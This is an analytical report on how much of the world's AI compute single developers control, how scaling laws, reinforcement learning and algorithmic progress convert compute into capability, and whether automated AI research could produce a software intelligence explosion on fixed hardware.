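*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a computer's location doesn't determine who uses it, since customers can rent it from abroad. American hyperscalers also own data centres in other countries, and Chinese companies rent some of their compute outside China. American companies may therefore control more of the world's AI compute than is located in the United States.

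### What one system could have

A developer has more of the world's compute than it uses to run any one of its models. OpenAI used half of its compute for inference in 2025. If all of that half had run a single model, the model would have had 5% to 7% of the world's operating compute. Copies of the model run by Microsoft, which OpenAI doesn't control, could have raised this to about 11%. OpenAI could have given one system 11% to 15% by stopping its research and its other products.

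Google could probably have given DeepMind all the compute that outside cloud customers weren't using, which would have been about 2.3 million H100e, or 14% to 19% of the world's operating compute. A single system running on all of DeepMind's share would still have needed to get four to six times as much useful work from each chip as everyone else to match the rest of the world. No Chinese developer could have come close to that share without combining most of the country's compute.

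## How much capability more compute buys

A rival with seven times as many chips can train a larger model, use more compute on each problem, or run more copies. A leader with fewer chips needs better methods to compensate. Researchers have measured how much some of these advantages improve performance, but mostly one at a time and on tests with known answers.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next token in a text. Its prediction error, called the loss, is low when it gives the right token a high probability. Scaling laws are formulas for how the loss falls as developers use more compute.

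An influential paper from 2020 led developers to spend extra compute mostly on more parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They calculated that Gopher, one of the largest models of the time, should have had a quarter as many parameters and four times as much training text. They trained such a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher, and it performed better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier mistake to extrapolating from the early part of training runs. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimate that correcting it was equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.75 to 4, with the largest models gaining most.

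Hoffmann and colleagues then made a mistake of their own, because their fitting software stopped before it found the best values. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from a graph and got this formula:

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.8172 is error that no amount of training removes. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow.

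Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade parameters against data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best balance by finding the N that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute. Because the two exponents are nearly equal, the best ratio stays at around 20 tokens per parameter across budgets. Developers often train on far more text than that, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run.

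Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. The formula gives it a loss of 1.8172 + 0.081 + 0.075, or 1.974. Ten times the compute allows about 3.16 times as many parameters and 3.16 times as many tokens, since 3.16 × 3.16 is about 10. The last two terms then shrink to 0.055 and 0.049, and the loss falls to 1.921.

| Compute compared with Chinchilla | Loss | Loss that more training could still remove |
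|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 10 | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 | 1.863 | 0.046 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible error, and halving that error takes about 50 times the compute. Having seven times a rival's compute therefore helps, but by much less than a factor of seven.

Loss is a poor measure of what a model can do, so benchmarks are useful too. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the newsletter writer tmychow used the trend across eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of each other, to estimate how much ten times the compute should help. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that estimate.

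### Reinforcement learning

Many of the gains since then have come from reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes it more likely to repeat the reasoning that led to right answers.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours studying how this scales. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

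success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is its ceiling. C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a run that uses ten times M makes 91% of the possible gain and one that uses 100 times M makes 99%. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, and the second half closely followed the prediction.

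The ceiling depends on the training method. Doing one step of the calculation more precisely raised it from 52% to 61%, a gap that a rival using the less precise method could never close by training longer. An advantage of this kind would support the view that a small share of compute is enough, but this one is small and easy to copy. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds that most runs stop long before they reach a ceiling, and that such curves predict results in mathematics reliably up to about twice the compute, but less reliably in coding and planning.

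Scaling up RL has added little to total training compute so far because developers started with very little RL. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord supposes that RL added 1% to the training compute of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Its successor o3 had ten times as much RL, which would have raised the total by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, as xAI's chart suggests it did for Grok 4, ten times as much RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

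Ord also estimates from OpenAI's charts that raising success on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the charts have few points and that one lacked numbers on its compute axis. It adds that success rises more than twice as steeply with Khatri and colleagues' method as with an older one. Ord's estimate could therefore be far too high for current methods, although the warning about cost doesn't depend on it.

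### Better models from less training compute

GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, but OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new reinforcement learning methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI could have used these methods on a larger model, but that would have taken more experiments and time, and competitors were catching up.

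Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used more compute in total to develop GPT-5 than to develop GPT-4.5. A smaller share of that compute went into the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development also rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI also publishes a capability index that combines many benchmarks, and lists the scores beside estimates of each model's training compute. The compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and the scores could be off by several points.

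| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model that came out half a year later and scored about the same. Part of this difference may come from how compute is counted. If a developer trains a small model on text that a large one wrote, it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute used to train the large one.

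On these figures, GPT-5's final run would take 16,000 H100e about 60 days at 40% of their peak speed. That much hardware is 0.1% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. So a very small share could be enough to train a model like GPT-5, if the developer already knew how. It would not be enough to run the experiments OpenAI needed to learn how, or to serve GPT-5's users.

### Thinking for longer

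A model can also use more compute after training by writing out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. Ord finds that using 100 times as much compute this way often raises success on a test from about 20% to 80%. He sees this for o1 on AIME, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME, and for several OpenAI models on the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles.

The curves are roughly straight on a logarithmic compute axis, and each tenfold increase in compute adds about 30 percentage points to the success rate. For example, a rival that could use 7.3 times as much compute on the same problem would gain about 26 points, going from 50% to 76%. That is a real advantage on hard problems, but it disappears on easy ones, where success is already near 100%. Some models also stop improving well below 80%.

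Longer thinking is a poor substitute for a better model. Two earlier estimates that Ord cites suggest that matching the benefit of 100 times as much training takes about 1,000 times as much inference. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that improving on tasks a model can already sometimes do often takes less compute through inference than through training. But it adds that more RL also lets models do tasks that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of thinking.

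### Many copies at once

All of these curves show one copy working for longer, so that each step can build on the last. Running many copies side by side gives a different result. If each copy independently has a chance p of solving a problem, and somebody can check the answers, the chance that at least one of n copies succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each copy independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 copies and 99% with 500. Adding copies beyond that barely raises the chance, and no number of copies helps if each one has zero chance of success.

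Copies of the same model also tend to fail on the same problems. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 60 problems and no chance of solving another 40. One copy solves about 30 problems and ten copies solve nearly all of the 60, but even a million copies solve none of the other 40.

Checking answers can be an obstacle too. It is easy to tell whether a program has broken into a computer, but nobody can quickly check a ten-year business plan. Without a check, copies of the AI system have to vote or rely on one another's judgement. If most of them make the same mistake, adding more copies only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

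Some work has to happen in order. If a tenth of a project consists of steps that must each wait for the one before, 10 copies of an AI system can finish the project at most 5.3 times as fast as one copy. A hundred copies can finish it at most 9.2 times as fast, and no number of copies can finish it more than 10 times as fast.

Rivals with most of the world's chips would therefore gain most in searches where many attempts can run at once and success is easy to recognise, such as looking for software flaws. They would gain much less in long projects where each step depends on the last result. Copies that cooperate may do better than this arithmetic suggests, because one copy's discovery can help the rest. Ord describes two extremely capable swarms of OpenAI's agents in 2026, one with 1,200 agents, but it is still unclear how much each additional agent adds.

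### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic efficiency improves when reaching a fixed level of capability takes less compute. Estimates of the rate of improvement vary widely. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the pre-training compute needed falls about 3-fold a year. Epoch AI's estimate from December 2025 was about 6-fold a year, with a range of 1 to 50. In the same month, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimated 16- to 60-fold.

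The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues used models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pre-training, so they missed the gains from RL. MIRI used models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, agrees that 3-fold is too low for what MIRI measured.

MIRI measured catch-up progress, the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Followers can learn from the model they are trying to match. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on a larger model's answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capability with about 3% of its training compute. The leader has no better model to learn from, so its methods probably improve more slowly than catch-up rates suggest.

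The estimate also depends on the method. For each level of capability, MIRI drew a line through the models that reached it with the least compute so far. The median slope gives progress of 16-fold a year, while an average that weights some levels more heavily gives 60-fold. Epoch AI warns that such lines often rest on a handful of models and have sometimes produced absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. Statistical models use more of the data, but they may falsely assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Developers also tune their models for well-known benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

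Part of the measured progress may come from larger training runs, because some methods save a larger share of the compute as runs grow. In one set of experiments, replacing an older design with a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating this trend to 10²³ operations gives a factor of more than 20,000, although nobody ran the experiment near that size.

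Epoch AI's article gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 50, and MIRI's forecasts about 20-fold over the next year, with a range of 2 to 200. The ranges overlap so much that choosing between the central figures hardly seems worthwhile.

### What a lead in time is worth

These rates make it possible to convert a lead in time into a productivity advantage. If methods improve g-fold a year, a leader whose methods are t years ahead gets g^t times as much from each unit of training compute. To have an advantage of a, it has to be this far ahead:

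t = ln(a) / ln(g)

| Advantage needed | Lead at 3-fold a year | At 6-fold | At 16-fold | At 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.8 years | 0.5 years | 0.3 years | 0.2 years |
| 7.3 | 1.8 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years | 0.5 years |
| 99 | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |

A leader with 12% of the world's compute would need an advantage of 7.3 to match everyone else combined, and a leader with 1% would need 99. OpenAI would have needed 2.5 to match the other four large developers combined. The leading American companies are at most about two months apart, and a two-month lead gives an advantage of only 1.2 at 3-fold a year and 2.0 at 60-fold a year. The last column probably overstates a leader's advantage, since it uses a catch-up rate.

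These rates all describe training, but parity depends on how much useful work each unit of compute does. Suppose a new method lets a developer train the same model with a tenth of the compute. Each copy of the model still needs as many chips to run, so the developer can't run more copies. It could use the saved compute to train a better model, which might do more with each token, but how much more depends on the task.

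The cost of running models is a closer measure of work per chip. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of reaching a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell only about 3-fold.

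If the cost of a given capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, it takes about 0.9 to 1.2 years to offset a 7.3-fold compute advantage and 2 to 2.9 years to offset a 99-fold one. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips, which rivals can buy too, so a leader relying on better software alone would need a longer lead than these figures.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag between open-weight and closed models shows how long rivals without a frontier model of their own would have to wait for an equivalent. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson) reports that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026. That gap was 8 points on the capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb,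 2026) used a different index in June 2026 and found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier.

The nine-month lag of Kimi K2.6 behind GPT-5 is counted differently, up to the end of May. Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026, only five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored higher.

Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, which developers can't tune their models for, as on public ones. Some of that difference could come from outside companies running the open models badly. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, open models lag by about seven months.

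If training efficiency improves 3-fold a year, a four-month lead in methods would give a 1.4-fold advantage, rising to 1.8-fold at 6-fold a year and 3.9-fold at 60-fold. An eight-month lead would give advantages of 2.1-fold, 3.3-fold and 15-fold at the same rates. A leader with 12% of the compute could therefore match everyone else through training efficiency only if the eight-month estimate and a rate near 60-fold a year were both right. Even then, its lead over other closed developers would have to be as long as its lead over open-weight ones.

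### Who gains when AI gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that better training methods help the developers with the most compute as well as small ones. Over time, a given capability takes less money to reach, which they call the access effect, and a given amount of money buys a more capable model, which they call the performance effect. Small developers can therefore reach capabilities that were recently at the frontier, but by then large developers have built more capable models.

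Suppose a small developer trains a model like Chinchilla, with a loss of 1.974 under the scaling formula, and a large developer uses ten times the compute and gets 1.921. If both then adopt a new method that lowers loss as much as another tenfold increase in compute would, the small developer reaches 1.921 and the large one reaches 1.886. The large developer is still ahead, but its lead in loss has shrunk from 0.053 to 0.035.

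Pilz and colleagues think the lead could still widen in practice, because large developers raise their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret. Methods that work best at large scale would further help large developers. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer cuts the compute needed for large training runs by a factor of 10 to 50, while some similar improvements helped little or even did harm in small-scale tests.

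Examples of the access effect are easy to find. According to IAPS, DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4 in late 2024 for about a tenth of the training cost. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects most frontier capabilities to be widely available in less than a year, some in models that run on a personal computer.

Followers have even caught up faster than equal access to methods would predict. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability 3-fold a year, its developer should have taken 2.2 years to match GPT-5. At 60-fold a year, it should have taken about seven months. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months. Distillation, tuning for benchmarks or an error in the estimate of GPT-5's compute could explain this.

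The claim that the largest developers reach new capabilities first holds only loosely. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026), a survey of the industry in the second quarter of 2026, puts OpenAI and Anthropic clearly ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. Only these five companies have been able to spend billions of dollars on a leading model. Yet Google had more compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic, and xAI couldn't use one of its two giant data centres. Grok 4 also scored slightly below GPT-5, despite using more than seven times the training compute. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that compute alone doesn't guarantee a powerful model. Competing at the frontier seems to require a lot of compute, but having more of it doesn't determine which company leads.

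Pilz and colleagues also expect leaders to lose their advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised over 99% of handwritten digits since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost no value for that task. In trading or law, where the aim is to beat an opponent, a slightly better model can still bring most of the rewards. Even when everyone's models are good enough for a task, a developer with more chips can run more copies or run them faster. Pilz and colleagues think this could help large developers defend against attacks by others, even after smaller rivals have caught up in quality.

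## Whether AI research can advance without more compute

Past rates of algorithmic progress come from years when developers were both hiring researchers and buying chips. Once AI systems can do the research, a developer can add researchers by running more copies, but their experiments will still need chips.

People who expect a software intelligence explosion think AI could improve AI software faster and faster while the hardware stays fixed. A developer with a small share of the world's chips might then get far ahead of its rivals without adding more. Sceptics reply that AI research depends on running experiments, so a million automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting for results.

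### Progress on fixed hardware

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the argument with a toy model. It begins with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. But the researchers find the easy ideas first, so the next doubling takes more papers. The table shows what happens if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, and if it takes one and a half times as many.

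| AI researchers | Papers for next doubling (3 times as many) | Months | Papers for next doubling (1.5 times as many) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Progress slows if the number of papers triples and speeds up if it grows by only 50%. In the second case, the arithmetic gives infinite progress after eight months, though real software would reach some physical limit before then.

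Eth and Davidson use r for the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. It determines how the doubling time changes:

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is 3, each takes 37% less time than the last, and if r is 0.7, each takes 35% longer. Progress could be fast for a while even as it slows. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

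To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. An Epoch AI analysis of image recognition gives 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The same method gives 0.8 for chess programs and 3.5 for programs that solve a kind of logic problem. They guess that r is between 1 and 4 for AI software today, after allowing for new capabilities, which efficiency measures miss.

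They then cut the guess to about 0.5 to 2, because all this evidence comes from a time when computing power was growing. More chips allowed more experiments, and each larger scale of training may have had easy improvements that nobody could try before. On fixed hardware, researchers would soon use these up. Within this range, progress could either speed up or slow down.

Training a new model also takes months, no matter how quickly AI researchers have ideas. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, since a developer can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut a training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model.

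### Three years of progress in one

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, estimates how much progress such a loop would produce. It assumes that a developer has replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, giving 900 times as much research labour. Davidson and Houlden think this would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. Their median estimate for r is 1.2. They guess that software could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times more efficient before reaching its limits.

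Like Sytsma, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation over their ranges, and it gave roughly these probabilities:

| Progress from software alone | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 20% | 10% |

A year's worth of progress here means what AI has recently gained in a year from more compute and better software together. Davidson and Houlden assume that each contributed half, so three years' worth of progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software improvement at the recent rate.

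They have little confidence in the exact numbers, and the distance to the limits is largely a guess. They also assume in their model that the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is exactly 1. If it is much lower, a shortage of chips would prevent the extra AI researchers from contributing much.

### A hundred times the researchers on the same chips

In Sytsma's model, the elasticity of substitution measured how easily AI could replace human workers. Here it measures how easily research labour can replace compute. Economists often use a formula in which this elasticity stays constant, however much of each input there is. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

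research effort = [½ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and σ is the elasticity. Suppose both inputs start at 1, so research effort is also 1. The developer then gets 100 times as much research labour but no more compute.

If σ is 2, labour substitutes well for compute. The formula becomes the square of the average of the two square roots:

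((√1 + √100) / 2)² = 5.5² ≈ 30

If σ is 0.5, labour substitutes badly, and the formula becomes:

2 / (1/1 + 1/100) ≈ 2

The same hundredfold increase in the workforce therefore produces either 30 times as much research or only twice as much. The difference gets larger as the workforce grows.

| Elasticity | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 100,000 times the labour | Highest possible effort |
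|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 25,000 | No limit |
| 1 | 10 | 320 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) conclude that if the elasticity is above 1, progress can keep accelerating as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, research effort runs into a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one proportionally easier to find. But in that case human researchers could cause an intelligence explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

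### The same laboratories, two answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. The data run from 2014 to 2024, but only DeepMind's cover the whole period. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute can easily be substituted for researchers, the companies should have responded by using far more compute per researcher.

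Companies used more compute per researcher when researchers' pay rose relative to the price of compute. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, so if relative pay doubled, a company would use about six times as much compute per researcher. This suggests that a lack of compute wouldn't hold back an intelligence explosion.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced total research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. They did this because results from small experiments may not hold for large models, and the largest models have been growing. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and an elasticity of 0 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra frontier-scale experiments.

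The same purchases by a hypothetical laboratory can support both answers to whether AI research can advance without more compute. The laboratory has always paid for one frontier-scale experiment per researcher, and researchers' pay hasn't changed.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit of compute | $1 | $0.10 |
| Units of compute per researcher | 100 | 10,000 |
| Price of one frontier-scale experiment | $100 | $1,000 |
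| Experiments per researcher | 1 | 1 |

The price of a unit of compute fell to a tenth of what it was, and each researcher used 100 times as many units, which implies an elasticity of 2, because 10² is 100. The price of an experiment, however, rose tenfold, and the number of experiments per researcher didn't change, which implies an elasticity of 0.

It's hard to say which version is closer to the truth. If total compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. However, the data for frontier-scale experiments are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this is practically the same as assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed. An error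 in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The estimate based on total compute is also less certain than it looks. It drops to about 1.5 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.9 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute another way. They call these results qualitatively similar to the main one, but an elasticity below 1 means research effort would have a ceiling, although a high one. They also had to guess many salaries, and they treat all researchers as equally good.

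### Why factories may be a poor guide

Before Whitfill and Wu's paper, sceptics had to use elasticities from other industries, such as one estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. If this applied to AI research, unlimited AI researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research.

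In the industries that economists studied, the ratio of workers to machines typically varied about twofold. An intelligence explosion could change the ratio of researchers to chips many thousandfold, and the formula may not hold at such extreme ratios. Elasticities also tend to be higher in the long run, because companies find new ways to work with the machines they have. This usually takes years, but AI researchers that think very fast might do it in days or weeks.

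The extra workers in these studies were no smarter or faster than the others, but AI systems that do research could become both. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if all of a developer's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. These are only opinions, but better researchers could plausibly learn more from a limited number of experiments by choosing them well, preventing bugs and stopping failing ones early.

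Davidson also thinks the scarce input is experiments, and that better software reduces the compute each one needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a given model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the scale of the largest models matter. The world could run fewer of those than ten years earlier, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence against an elasticity near 0. It is weaker evidence against one of 0.7, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and may have made up for the lost experiments.

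Davidson concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, partly because he finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers couldn't speed up progress at least tenfold. In the table above, 0.83 and 1 give fairly similar results with 100 times the labour but very different ones with 100,000 times. He therefore expects a compute bottleneck to stop an explosion late rather than early. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone will, in under a year, have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 100,000.

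### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use newer evidence to ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers or compute. Whitfill and Wu are among the authors, and the paper calls their earlier results inconclusive. It avoids having to know the elasticity of substitution by looking directly at how much better AI raises research effort. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of three effects is greater than 1:

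(effect of research effort on algorithms) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithms on AI capability) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the effect of research effort on algorithms at 1, because they estimate that both have been tripling each year. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, and on that scale the effect of algorithms on capability is 6.5. The remaining effect, that of capability on research productivity, must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

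Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. If that is true, and AI gave them no help in February 2025, each point raised their productivity by about 9%, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. At 15% per point, their productivity would have risen about ninefold.

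The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the feedback loop doesn't seem strong enough yet. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If productivity had doubled over the last four points, each of those would have added 19%. The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency improves 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, while research effort triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, two of the authors call their numbers very loose and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

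### What developers report

Nearly all the evidence on automated AI research inside companies comes from the companies themselves, including every figure in the table. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of the companies' figures, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI. Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude leads.

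| Developer | What it reported | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude makes engineers four times as productive | It is the engineers' own estimate |
| Anthropic | Engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | More code isn't necessarily more progress |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview beat researchers on 64% of research decisions, compared with 50% for models from 2025 | Choosing well is only one part of research |
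| Anthropic | Claude led 26% of research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings |
| OpenAI | The share of research compute running its coding models grew 100-fold in six months | It may have started from almost nothing |
| OpenAI | The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August | It measures use, not results |

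METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) doubts that Anthropic's staff can estimate the speed-up accurately, since METR's own research found that people answer such questions badly. The 26% figure doesn't measure speed. If all that work took no time and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests don't show how much AI speeds up its own development. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, concludes that the existing evidence is insufficient and depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

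OpenAI's spending figure shows that using AI to do research takes compute. At $1.95 an hour, $600 a day would rent about 13 H100-equivalent chips around the clock for each researcher. If OpenAI counted the spending at the prices its customers pay, the actual number of chips would be lower. Even so, those chips can't run experiments at the same time.

The results of an outside test were less impressive. The Decoder reports that METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model that people had already optimised heavily, and the models made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest by picking the low-hanging fruit. Once the easy improvements have been made, further progress depends on whether better agents can make the harder ones.

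### When research succeeds but capability doesn't

Automated research can also stall for reasons other than a shortage of experiments. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than people can check it. AI may also improve some parts of a system much more than others. If two processes each used half of a training run's compute, and AI researchers reduced one's use to zero, the run would still need half as much compute as before.

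Compute can even limit progress after researchers have found a better method. Some methods, including the transformer, save more compute in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. If AI researchers raise A to 1,000, capability is still 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the new algorithms. Doubling T to 20 then raises capability to 400. Real methods are unlikely to depend on scale this strongly, but the more strongly they do, the less a developer can gain from research alone.

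### What this means for a small share

Suppose a developer has an eighth of the world's research compute and is the only one with AI systems that can do research well, which give it 100 times its original research labour. Its rivals together have seven times its compute and seven times its original labour, so their pooled research effort would be seven times its original effort, whatever the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. If the elasticity were 2, the developer's own effort would be about 30 times its original level, and it could out-research all its rivals combined. If the elasticity were 0.5, its effort would only about double, though it would still be about twice as fast as a single rival of its own size.

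This advantage lasts only until the rivals have equally good AI researchers. After that, their combined effort is again seven times the developer's, whatever the elasticity.

The developer therefore has to gain a large enough productivity advantage from its faster research before its rivals catch up. The table assumes that the developer's software takes one month to double at first, that each doubling makes every chip twice as productive, and that its rivals' software doesn't improve.

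| r | Time to gain 7.3-fold (needed with 12% of compute) | Time to gain 99-fold (needed with 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.9 months | 18 months |
| 1 | 2.9 months | 6.6 months |
| 3 | 2.0 months | 2.6 months |

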